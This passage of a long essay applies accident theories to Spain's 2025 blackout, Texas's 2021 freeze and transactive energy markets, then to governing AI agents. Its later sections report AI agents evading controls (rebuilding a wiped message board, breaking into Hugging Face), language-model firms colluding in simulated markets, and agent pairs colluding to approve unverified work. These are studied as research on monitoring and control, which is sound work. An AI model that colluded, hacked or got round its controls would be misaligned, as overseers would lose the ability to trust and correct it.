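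After the blackout, Red Eléctrica ran more plants that could control voltage and made solar plants change their output more gradually. On 12 June 2025 Spain revised its rules to let renewable plants help control voltage, but pv Europe reported later that year that full implementation would take several more months. The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, include automatic switching of reactors, voltage-control mode wherever possible, checks on relay settings and a voltage limit of 420 kV. The panel also urged national authorities to enforce their rules with incentives and penalties.

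### Perrow: some accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow would not have expected these repairs to be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that the structure of some technologies makes occasional disasters inevitable, however good their operators and managers are. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from that structure, even if they are rare.

Perrow looked at two properties of systems, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators did not realise that the valve was still open. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next and there is little slack, so people cannot pause the process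 while they work out what is wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to control. Their complexity means people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for this, so it requires central authority and drilled responses. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. He concluded that society should abandon technologies such as nuclear power, where the possible disasters were too great, and restrict or improve others.

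The blackout fits much of this description. The procedure that calmed the swings also raised the voltage, and the emergency scheme that cut off customers very probably did too. The coupling was so tight that the grid collapsed less than 30 seconds after the disconnection near Granada. But Perrow had classed power grids as tightly coupled systems with fairly simple interactions. That may have been reasonable in 1984, before thousands of solar plants started responding to prices every 15 minutes, but it shows how hard it is to judge a system's complexity before an accident.

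Engineers already knew that solar plants with a fixed power factor could not steady the voltage, and the remedy was awaiting approval, which is another reason not to call the blackout inevitable. Loosening the coupling by weakening links to neighbouring countries might stop some failures from spreading, but it could also make recovery harder, since Spain restarted much of its grid with power from France and Morocco.

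### Rasmussen: drifting towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, offered a different explanation of how well-run systems become dangerous. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and workers try to avoid overload, and both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest of the three to see.

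Layers of protection can hide the movement. If a system has four safeguards and somebody neglects one, nothing happens, so the saving seems harmless. Four organisations may each neglect a different safeguard for the same reason. Rasmussen pointed out that how far each organisation can safely go therefore depends on what the others have done, which it may not know. He recommended making the boundary of safe operation visible and giving people practice in coping near it, because campaigns urging more care do not remove the pressures.

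Spain's grid shows some signs of such drift. A gas plant that was due to help control voltage in the south became unavailable on 27 April. Red Eléctrica scheduled a replacement only until 9:00 the next morning, because voltages had been satisfactory and it expected them to remain so. On the day of the blackout, 11 nuclear, coal and gas plants were connected. There had been 12 on 13 other days that year, which had passed without trouble. Red Eléctrica was relying on the remaining plants to absorb enough reactive power, but their owners faced no penalty if they did not.

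But drift is easy to find after an accident, and these facts do not show that saving money was the motive. Red Eléctrica also could not have located the boundary from Rasmussen's model alone. It would have needed to know the plants' real relay settings and how much reactive power they would absorb in practice.

### Leveson: accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built on Rasmussen's work and drew a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) sets out a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when nobody enforces the limits that a system must stay within to be safe. This can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, as Spain's emergency scheme did.

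An analyst first decides which losses to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them, and what limits would rule out those states. For a grid, one limit would be that the voltage must never reach a level at which plants disconnect. The analyst then draws the control structure, with relays and operators near the bottom, companies above them, and public authorities and lawmakers at the top. Each controller sends instructions down and needs information back. Each also has a model of what it controls, and that model may be wrong.

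In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method for finding dangers in advance, an analyst looks for four ways an action can be unsafe. An operator might fail to switch on a reactor when the voltage is high, or switch one on when the voltage is already low. The operator might also switch it on too late or off too soon. The analyst then asks what could cause each case. A reactor might come on too late because the switching is manual, the display is slow or the operator is busy with another task, such as damping a grid oscillation.

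This approach explains the Spanish case better than Perrow's does. It explains both the slow reactors and the outdated rules with the same concepts, since an authority that takes years to approve a change is also a controller that acts too late. It also leads to specific remedies. The panel recommended many of these, and researchers are developing others. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, describe software that predicts which relays will act after a first disconnection and calculates a fast injection or absorption of reactive power to keep them from acting. In simulations, the software flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the period studied. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) calculates how much fast-acting reserve a grid needs, and where, to stop such a cascade.

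Both methods depend on accurate information about relays, which investigators struggled to obtain in Spain. Leveson's model is also hard to prove wrong, because after any accident an analyst can find some control that was missing. An analysis made in advance may list hundreds of possible failures without identifying which are worth spending money to prevent. Such an analysis also works best when somebody has thought of the danger, and this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

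### Hollnagel and Woods: the capacity to adapt

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two founders of resilience engineering, point out that most work goes well because people adjust to situations that plans and procedures never quite fit. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Hollnagel calls the usual aim of having as few things as possible go wrong "Safety-I", and proposes "Safety-II", which aims to have as many things as possible go right. He thinks the same everyday adjustments produce both successes and failures, so organisations should study ordinary work as well as accidents. A resilient organisation can respond to events, monitor what is happening, learn from experience and anticipate what may happen next.

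Woods focuses on what happens when events exceed what a system was designed for. Every unit, whether a person, a team or a machine, can adapt only so far. A brittle system collapses suddenly at that limit, while one with what Woods calls "graceful extensibility" can stretch further, often by using capacity from neighbouring units. Woods and Matthieu Branlat (2011) describe some typical ways adaptation fails. A system may use up its ability to respond faster than it can restore it. Its parts may also work at cross-purposes, each solving its own problem while making another's worse.

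Both patterns appear in the half-hour before the blackout. The operators handled the swings successfully, but each time they used up some of their ability to control the voltage. By 12:30 they were waiting for a gas plant that could not come online in time. Plants later disconnected to protect their equipment, which raised the voltage for those still connected. Woods's theory suggests tracking how much capacity to respond remains, and an index of this might have warned the control room while the voltage still looked normal.

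Human adaptation mattered most during the recovery. Operators tried and failed to restart several regions from their own plants, so they supplied those regions from neighbouring ones. By 7:00 the next morning they had restored 99.95 per cent of Spain's demand. During the cascade, nobody could have improvised a response in the three seconds between the losses in Badajoz and the loss of step with Europe. Only equipment that was already connected and set to respond could have helped.

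In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson attacked Hollnagel's argument. She considers his Safety-I a caricature, because safety engineers in fields such as aviation have long designed dangers out of systems, not just counted failures. She would also rather change a poor design than rely on workers to adapt to it, because that reliance can leave the people with the least power over the design responsible for making it safe.

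Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite had anticipated part of this in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), where they present the two approaches as complementary and expect many existing methods to remain in use. The resilience engineers also answer that no designer can foresee every situation, so somebody will always have to adapt, and an organisation that ignores this may remove the slack and skill people need to adapt.

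Leveson has the better argument about the cascade, because even skilled operators could not replace automatic voltage control. Studying successes could also have misled Red Eléctrica, because the earlier days with few plants all counted as successes. But her critics are right about the restart, when people had to deal with failures that their plans had not prevented. The two sides are also closer than they seem, because a plant in voltage-control mode is a designed control in Leveson's sense and also gives the grid the spare capacity to adapt that Woods wants.

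### The systems approach to AI

Several recent authors apply Leveson's approach to AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mistake the quality of a component for the safety of a system. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, such as sick and healthy patients.) Harm depends on who uses a model, for what, and under what pressures, and the model's scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment don't measure these. One of their examples is software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

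Kroll and colleagues also argue that disasters are not usually freak events. In the cases they review, such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, some people knew of the danger but organisations failed to act. They recommend senior safety staff, records that show who decided what, serious reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who keep looking for faults. OpenAI's failure to act on early signs that its agents were misbehaving in 2026 supports this part of their argument.

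They are less convincing when they dismiss concern about risks from AI itself as a distraction from real systems, because the same methods can be used to study those risks. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied Leveson's method to a published plan for preventing an AI company's own agent from leaking data. He found that it could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss. If a second AI model monitors such an agent, for example, the analyst would ask how the monitor might let a leak through, block harmless work, raise the alarm after the data has leaked, or lift a restriction too early.

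The method takes time, which may limit its adoption. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning. They concluded that STPA could give risk assessment a useful structure, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

AI agents can also act to get around their controls, which a generator cannot do with its relay. OpenAI's agents, for example, replaced the message board that the company had wiped. An analyst therefore has to ask, for every control on an agent, whether the agent could disable it, avoid it or give it false information.

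## Household electricity devices that respond to prices

On the morning of the Spanish blackout, solar plants cut their output in response to a price that did not reflect voltage. An earlier experiment in the north-western United States tried to build a physical limit into the price. It tested transactive energy, in which devices such as thermostats and water pumps bid automatically for electricity. The resulting price determines which devices run, so a dispatcher does not have to send orders to each one.

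The experiment took place in 2006–07, mostly on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. Demand there was growing quickly, and losing a major power line in very cold weather could have caused a voltage collapse. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs the region's main lines, was looking for alternatives to building more lines.

*Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes the experiment, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led. Its main aim was to keep the power flowing through a simulated local line below a limit. The laboratory's computers added up the demand of scattered homes and buildings as if they shared this line. The laboratory set the limit at 1,500 kilowatts (kW) until late September 2006, then 500 kW until early December and 750 kW until the end of March 2007.

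### Four groups of households

The laboratory wanted 200 homes but found only 112 that qualified and agreed to take part. Each home received a thermostat that could communicate with the laboratory, a remote switch for its water heater, and a meter that recorded when it used electricity. The homes were split into four groups of similar size.

| Group | Experimental price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
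| Fixed price | 8.1 cents at all times |
| Time of use | About 4 cents off-peak and 12 cents at peak (5 and 13.5 in summer), and 35 cents in announced emergencies |
| Real time | A new price every five minutes |
| Control | None |

The laboratory chose the control group at random and then tried to give the other households the contract they preferred. More than half had ranked the real-time contract first, perhaps because the laboratory had told them it offered the largest payments. Differences between the groups may therefore partly reflect which households wanted which contract.

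Households continued to pay their usual electricity bills. Each month the laboratory also put money into an account for every household with an experimental price, and deducted the cost of the household's electricity at that price. The household kept whatever was left, about $150 on average over the experiment. An account could not fall below zero, so no household could lose money by taking part.

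### How a thermostat turned comfort into a bid

People on the real-time contract chose a temperature and a setting somewhere between "maximum comfort" and "maximum economy". The system did the rest. When a home needed heating, it calculated

bid = average price + (chosen temperature − room temperature) × kσ/D

The average price and σ, a measure of how much prices varied, covered the previous 24 hours. The comfort setting determined D, the number of degrees below the chosen temperature that the household would accept, and k, a number from 1 to 3.

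Suppose the average price is $75 per megawatt-hour (MWh), σ is $25, and a household chooses 20 °C but will accept 15 °C, with k = 2. Each degree below 20 °C then adds $10 to the bid, so a room at 18 °C produces a bid of $95. With a setting closer to maximum comfort, say D = 2.5 and k = 3, each degree adds $30 and the same room produces a bid of $135.

Once the auction sets a price, the thermostat uses the formula in reverse to find its new target. At a price of $85, the first household's target is 19 °C, so the heating comes on. At $110 the target is 16.5 °C, and the heating stays off until the room has cooled that far. The household can override this at any time.

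About two thirds of the thermostat settings the laboratory recorded were in the middle of the range, where every real-time thermostat started. With another 22 per cent, the thermostat did not respond to the price at all. Some people complained when their heating came on in the middle of a winter night. They had chosen an option that heated the house above the set temperature when electricity was cheap, and the laboratory advised them to switch it off.

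Each bid combined in one number how cold the room was and how much its occupants minded, and the occupants could change it whenever they liked. A central controller would have needed to know both things for every room.

### One round of the auction

Every five minutes, a computer ranked the bids from highest to lowest and the supply offers from cheapest to most expensive, and found the price at which they met. Economists call this a double auction because buyers and sellers both bid.

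In a hypothetical round of bidding, the line can carry 500 kW at the wholesale price of $50 per MWh. A small generator offers another 30 kW at $377 per MWh, which is about the price of power from the experiment's gas turbine. The buyers bid as follows.

| Buyer | Power wanted | Highest price it will pay | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights, ovens and other uses that cannot wait | 440 kW | Any price | 440 kW |
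| Heaters in cold rooms | 20 kW | $140 | 460 kW |
| Pumps for a low reservoir | 30 kW | $110 | 490 kW |
| Heaters in cool rooms | 10 kW | $95 | 500 kW |
| Heaters in nearly warm rooms | 25 kW | $80 | 525 kW |
| Pumps for a nearly full reservoir | 15 kW | $60 | 540 kW |

All six would pay $50, but together they want 40 kW more than the line can carry. Any price between $80 and $95 keeps the first four running and the last two off, so suppose the computer announces $90. The generator stays off because none of the buyers who missed out would pay $377.

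Five minutes later, the heated rooms are warmer and their bids have dropped, while the other rooms are slightly colder and their bids have risen, so heating may switch to them. Over an hour, the heaters share the line without anyone setting a schedule.

Suppose people come home and start cooking, and the demand that cannot wait rises to 510 kW. The price jumps to $377, every heater and pump stops, and the generator supplies the last 10 kW. If that demand reaches 540 kW, no price can balance the market, because the line and the generator together supply only 530 kW. In the real experiment, this happened once in more than 100,000 rounds, when the line carried 520 kW for five minutes although its limit was 500 kW.

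### What the experiment achieved

Apart from those five minutes, the market kept the flow below the limit all year. The size of the reduction depends on how it is measured. Hammerstrom and colleagues used the bids to estimate what demand would have been at an average price. On that basis, the highest loads fell by about 5 per cent under the 750 kW limit and up to 20 per cent under the 500 kW limit. The average weekly peak in power drawn through the line, which also reflects the help from local generators, fell by 19 and 30 per cent respectively. A later summary by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gives a sustained reduction of 15 per cent, and up to 50 per cent for as long as three days.

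Households contributed only part of this. The laboratory controlled about 75 kW of appliances in the homes that responded to prices, while generators, most of them simulated, supplied up to about 350 kW. Communication was also unreliable, with between 55 and 80 per cent of the expected meter readings arriving, depending on the group. If a home's meter did not report in a round, the computer left that home out of the total, even though its demand would still have been present on a real line.

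Experimental bills were 27 per cent lower than the control group's for real-time households and 30 per cent lower for time-of-use households. Some of the real-time saving may have come from lower prices rather than changed behaviour. The real-time households used as much electricity as the control group, and the wholesale price was usually around 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the fixed contract's 8.1 cents.

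The simple time-of-use contract also cut the ordinary daily peak more than the real-time contract did. But homes on that contract all changed their demand at the same moments, when the peak period began and ended. On autumn weekends, when people got up later, the contract may have made the peak worse. The real-time price usually followed the wholesale price, but when demand reached the line's limit, it rose by as much as was needed to keep demand within that limit.

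The market had the least effect on demand in severe cold. In early December 2006, few rooms were warm enough to delay heating, so demand stayed close to what it would have been without the market. When the laboratory raised the limit that Friday, demand rose above its normal level for nearly half a day because the heaters still had to do most of the heating they had postponed.

### When buyers react to the last price

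Many proposals for real-time pricing leave out the bids. The grid operator sends customers the wholesale price and lets them react. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) showed that this can make prices unstable.

The operator in the model does not know how customers will respond to a price. It assumes that demand in the next five minutes will be the same as in the last five, and sets the price at the cost of supplying that amount. Customers change their demand in response to the new price, and that demand determines the next price.

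Suppose customers buy 100 − a·p units at price p, and producers supply b·p units. So a measures how strongly buyers respond to price and b how strongly producers do. If the operator sets each price to match supply to the last demand, then

p(t+1) = (100 − a·p(t))/b

Supply and demand balance at a price of 100/(a + b). With b = 1, that price is 66.7 for a = 0.5 and 45.5 for a = 1.2. In both cases, the price starts at 50.

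| Step | Price when a = 0.5 | Price when a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 52 |
| 3 | 68.8 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 34.1 |
| 6 | 66.4 | 59.0 |

At each step, the distance from the balancing price is multiplied by −a/b, so it shrinks if a is smaller than b and grows if a is larger. This is the same as the regulator in the theory of feedback that overcorrects, with k = 1 + a/b, so the limit k = 2 corresponds to a = b. When a = 1.2, the price falls below zero at the thirteenth step. With a new price every five minutes, that would take just over an hour. In practice, demand would reach some physical limit before then.

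The general result applies to both straight and curved supply and demand lines. It guarantees stability if buyers respond less to price than producers do at every possible price. As the ratio of buyers' response to producers' approaches one, the bound on how much prices can fluctuate grows without limit. In one simulated market where nearly all demand responded to prices, volatility was 51 times as high as with no response. In another, where most demand did not respond, it roughly doubled.

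This result weakens the case for using smarter devices to stabilise the grid. Thermostats, batteries and car chargers that react to every price change make a small disturbance larger, while people who rarely check the price keep it small. Roozbehani and colleagues found that a few customers on real-time prices would do little harm, but that a large share of demand responding to prices is dangerous. Better forecasting, which predicted demand from several past periods, could settle prices after a small disturbance but usually not after a large one.

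Devices that bid before the price is set avoid this particular loop. Their bids specify how much they will buy at each price, so the computer can solve 100 − a·p = b·p directly. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, it announces a price of 45.5 in the first round and doesn't need to correct it.

The water heaters on the Olympic Peninsula reacted to prices without bidding. The system couldn't read their temperature, so the laboratory switched them off at random, with a probability that rose with the price. On a middle setting, the chance was about a third when the price was one standard deviation above average. The randomness kept the heaters from all stopping at once, though there were only a few dozen, so their effect on the price was small anyway.

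Bids also covered only the next five minutes, so they did not reflect how much heating a cold house would need later. This is why demand rebounded in December. The experiment could not test whether such a market would disturb the regional wholesale price, because it used the previous day's price and was far too small to affect the regional market.

### Texas runs out of power

In Texas, the prospect of very high prices during a shortage is supposed to encourage companies to keep power plants ready. In early 2021, the wholesale price could rise as high as $9,000 per MWh, or $9 per kilowatt-hour. A severe freeze that February showed that high prices can do little to help once the plants have failed.

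*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), an investigation by the federal energy commission (FERC) and the organisation that sets reliability standards for the grid (NERC), reconstructs the emergency. Shortly after midnight on 15 February, plants were failing so fast that the grid's frequency began to drop. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered the first power cuts to customers at 1:20 am, but more plants failed. At one point, operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically, and losing it could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

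An auction held every five minutes would have run once, perhaps twice, in that time. The operators cut off more customers and the frequency recovered. By that evening they had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand, and the cuts went on for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, most from causes connected with the outages.

During the first day, the price sometimes fell when it should have risen, dropping to about $1,200 while operators were disconnecting customers (S&P Global, 2021). Disconnected customers use no electricity, so the cuts lowered the demand used to set the price just when the shortage was worst. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2021) called this an anomaly and ordered ERCOT to count the missing demand, which put the price at the $9,000 cap. The change took effect at 10:15 that night (ERCOT, 2021), but operators still had to keep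 customers disconnected for two more days.

Higher prices could not restart plants that had frozen. FERC and NERC attribute 44 per cent of plant failures in Texas and the neighbouring states affected by the freeze to equipment freezing, and 31 per cent to fuel problems, mainly a shortage of natural gas. The power cuts made the gas shortage worse because some gas facilities needed electricity to keep supplying the power plants.

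Plant owners had to respond to the prospect of high prices before the freeze, by protecting their equipment. The potential income was large, since a 100 MW plant that ran for 48 hours at the price cap would have earned about $43 million. Yet 81 per cent of the failures due to freezing happened at temperatures that the plants were supposedly designed to withstand. Texas had suffered a similar freeze in 2011, and many owners had not followed the recommendations made afterwards. Protection costs money every year, but a freeze like this may pay for it only once in a decade. An owner whose plant fails also loses only the income from its electricity, and does not bear the harm to customers who lose their heating. Even a well-prepared gas plant stops if its supplier's wells freeze.

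Bidding devices could have let each home keep a fridge and a fan running while other appliances waited, which would have been better than cutting off whole neighbourhoods. But 20,000 MW was nearly 29 per cent of the state's record winter demand, and the shortage lasted for days. On the Olympic Peninsula, heaters could be delayed for a while in mild weather but provided little flexibility in severe cold.

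Passing the wholesale price on to households would also have been very hard on them. At the price cap, a home using 50 kilowatt-hours a day would have owed $450 a day. Some Texans had contracts linked to the wholesale price and received enormous bills. The households on the Olympic Peninsula never faced that risk, so their willingness to take part is weak evidence of whether people would accept a market in which they could lose money.

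ERCOT then held prices at the cap for too long, according to the market's independent monitor, Carrie Bivens. She wrote that it should have ended the intervention just before midnight on 17 February, when it withdrew the last order to cut off customers, S&P Global reported. Texas later lowered the cap to $5,000, as E&E News' *Texas slaps down $9,000 power prices after blackout chaos* reported. FERC and NERC recommended mandatory protection against cold and a way for owners to recover the cost. That would combine a rule with an incentive, and protection would not depend on each owner's guess about the next freeze.

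### Traders who exploited California's rules

The Texas market failed mainly because plants broke down. In California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, some companies, including the energy company Enron, also profited by exploiting the market's rules.

To relieve overloaded lines, California paid companies to schedule power in the opposite direction to the flow. In a scheme called Death Star, Enron scheduled such a flow and collected the payment, then sent the same power back to its starting point on lines outside the state operator's control, so the overloaded line got no relief. In another scheme, Ricochet, traders exploited a price cap that did not apply to imports. They bought power inside California, moved it out of the state on paper and sold it back as an import at a higher price.

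These schemes were only part of the cause of the crisis. A drought had reduced the supply of hydroelectric power, and most customers paid frozen retail prices that gave them no reason to use less. Staff at the federal energy commission concluded in 2003 that a supply shortage and a badly flawed market design were the root causes, and that manipulation had made matters worse. The thermostats on the Olympic Peninsula could not have devised such schemes, because they bid by a formula that the laboratory had written and had no way to look for a more profitable one.

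### A model for governing AI agents?

Lynne Kiesling, an economist who helped set up the Olympic Peninsula market and co-wrote the laboratory's report, argued on her website, Knowledge Problem, in 2026 that such markets are a precedent for governing AI agents. She was responding to a new formal theory of incentives for AI agents, and wrote after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Kiesling objects that developers usually evaluate an AI system once and then release it. She contrasts this with a market, where every deviation changes the price and the new price pushes demand back. An AI system trained to maximise a reward has no such balancing force, so it keeps raising its score even when a higher score no longer serves the developer's real aim. She sees this as a large part of why Goodhart's law causes so much trouble in AI.

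She separates markets that send prices to devices from those that set prices from the devices' bids, and considers only the second kind self-correcting. Roozbehani and colleagues give a better reason to prefer bids. Sending wholesale prices to devices can also create a feedback loop, but the loop acts on old information and may be unstable.

Kiesling overstates the evidence when she writes that the homes' power line operated under "a real, binding, time-varying capacity constraint". The limit was binding and real heaters switched off, but the laboratory had invented both the line and the limit, so nothing would have overheated if the market had failed.

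Her argument also draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted tended to share design principles. Kiesling identifies four of them in transactive energy. Boundaries are clear because rules state which devices may take part and how much the line can carry. Somebody can revise the rules as conditions change. Meters monitor what each device uses. The payment rules use graduated penalties to discourage strategic bidding, without excluding anyone outright.

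The second of these matches only loosely. Ostrom meant that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, whereas Kiesling accepts "a system operator or other entity" doing so. On the Olympic Peninsula, households could choose their comfort settings and override their thermostats, but the laboratory wrote the market's rules. Kiesling is right that somebody must be able to change the rules when circumstances change. For AI agents, it matters a great deal whether the company selling them, a public authority or the people whose files and money the agents handle can do this.

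Prices also require a quantity that can be measured in interchangeable units. The Olympic Peninsula market worked because every kilowatt on the line had the same effect, and the laboratory could state the limit as a number. Agents could reasonably bid for computing power and bandwidth, which are also interchangeable, but many of the harms that agents cause can't be measured this way. If agents had to bid for the right to send emails, the price would limit how many they sent, but an email containing a stolen password would cost the same as a meeting reminder.

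A reader who replied to Kiesling on Knowledge Problem also objected that some harms are complete before any price can change. Two tools that are each safe alone might together leak private data in a fraction of a second, and an auction held every five minutes would be too late to prevent it. More frequent auctions would not solve this, because the first leak does the damage. By contrast, when a heater on the Olympic Peninsula lost an auction, the room cooled slightly and the heater could bid again five minutes later.

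The reader would use prices to share out computing power and bandwidth, and add an automatic check that every action must pass before it takes effect. This division of work is sensible, but the check is a form of approval, so someone must still work out in advance which combinations of harmless-looking actions it should stop.

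## AI sellers in a simulated market: rules, sanctions and rewards

The markets that Kiesling recommends for AI agents correct themselves only if the sellers compete, but two sellers can often earn more by not competing. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written ban or automatic fines would prevent this.

### Two firms and two products

In each run, two language models acted as rival firms that made the same two products. Every round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The firms could not message each other, but both saw past outputs, prices and profits, and each kept notes for later rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

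The set-up followed an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while the other had the opposite costs. The price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms made. If the firms competed, each would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about $1,444 a round. If each instead made 60 units of its cheaper product and left the other to its rival, it would earn $1,800, and the price would rise from about $63 to $70. Lin and colleagues found that language models soon divided the market in roughly this way without anyone telling them to.

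Stability here meant keeping each firm's output close to what an independent competitor would choose. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured departures from this in two ways. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product, so it is 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products.

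Even competing firms specialise a little, because each has a cheaper product. The researchers therefore calculated how far each measure exceeded its competitive level and converted these differences into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run counted as severe if, for example, concentration was more than 80 per cent above the competitive level. With Lin and colleagues' figures, complete division of the market would put concentration 86 per cent above that level.

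### A ban and a ladder of fines

In 90 runs, the firms had no rules. In another 90, their instructions included a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production to raise prices. They were also told that someone might monitor their decisions, but nobody enforced the ban.

In the remaining 90 runs, published rules set out the sanctions for a firm whose behaviour looked collusive. Every round, a simple program checked for high concentration, specialisation, and outputs that moved together or stopped varying. A firm first received a warning. If the pattern continued, the firm lost 35 per cent of its profit for the round, and repeated violations raised this to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum fine of $200. The program could also remove a persistent offender from the market for several rounds.

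Firms could also recover from sanctions. Warnings expired, and two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit that lowered a firm's fine by one level. Before each decision, each firm read a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

| | No rules | Written ban | Automatic sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
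| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The researchers paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with itself and with the other two. Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. Severe collusion occurred in 40 runs with the ban and 45 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

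The program took action against firms in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. The scheme therefore worked largely by correcting firms' behavior, not through the rules alone. Its monitor had access to every firm's output and could act within a round.

The comparison does not show which part of the scheme mattered most. The notices included advice to diversify, and no group received this advice without the fines. Firms under the ban read the same text every round and never learned whether they had broken the ban.

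The score has weaknesses too. The program punished mostly the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the score could fall without collusion falling (Goodhart's law). Two firms that cut their output of both products equally could charge high prices and still score 0.

The score can also overstate collusion. In Lin and colleagues' study, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did this, the price would be $57.50, lower than under competition, yet the run would count as severe collusion. The main results of the 2026 experiment cover profits but not prices. Profits fell by 16 per cent with sanctions, and part of that fall was the fines themselves, so it is unclear how much buyers would have gained.

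Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, new competitors and much else. They also used small, fast models from 2025, and stronger models might find the gaps in the rules sooner.

### How large a fine has to be

A firm that cares only about profit will stop colluding if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

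pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the authority detects the collusion and acts, S is the resulting loss to the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

Suppose two firms make one product, and the margin on each unit (price minus cost) is 90 − Q, where Q is their total output. If its rival makes 30 units, a firm earns most by making 30 as well. The margin is then 30 and each firm earns 900. If they agree to make only 22.5 units each, the margin rises to 45 and each earns 1,012.5. Collusion therefore earns each firm an extra 112.5 a round. If the authority catches it with probability 0.25, the fine on each firm must exceed 112.5/0.25 = 450 to make collusion unprofitable on average.

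How large the fine must be therefore depends on how well the authority monitors. If it catches only one case in 20, the fine must exceed 2,250, which is more than two rounds of profit and may be more than the firm can pay. Delay also raises the required fine. If the authority inspects every ten rounds, the firm can gain 1,125 between inspections, and with a 0.25 chance of detection the fine needed is 4,500.

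False alarms weaken deterrence further, because a firm that may be fined anyway has less reason to behave. If f is the chance that the authority fines an innocent firm, the condition becomes

(p − f)S ≥ Δπ

With p = 0.25 and f = 0.10, the fine must rise from 450 to 750, and an honest firm will lose an average of 75 a round to wrongful fines. If the monitor flags honest and colluding firms equally often, no fine is large enough to deter collusion. Fines do not replace monitoring, but the authority can check less often if it can impose large ones.

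### Do AI agents respond to penalties?

The formula assumes that firms collude because it is profitable, but it is hard to tell from output or prices alone whether that is their reason. In the example, a firm that secretly raises its output from 22.5 to 33.75 units earns 1,139 that round, while its partner's profit falls to 759. Collusion between profit-seeking firms therefore lasts only if each expects the other to retaliate against cheating.

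Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether AI sellers punish a rival that cuts its price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Small language models trained against a rival that copied their prices kept their own prices high but never reacted to a cut. Models trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts. When each kind was paired with a copy of itself, both earned about the same cartel profits, though only the second kind could punish a price cut. Its punishment was strong enough to make a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Of nine language models given instructions but no such training, only one punished price cuts.

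The firms in the 2026 experiment also had instructions but no special training, so some may have specialised out of habit. In that case, the advice to diversify may have changed their behaviour more than the fines did.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that fines alone are enough. In the study, pairs of AI agents checked each other's programming work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading a complete record of the tests, but messages were limited to 200 characters, far too few for such a record. Correct verdicts earned 10 points, and the pairs learned to accept work after reading only a summary. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents did this, then changed the rewards for pairs that had already started colluding.

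| Collusive rounds after the change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 83% | 100% | 100% |
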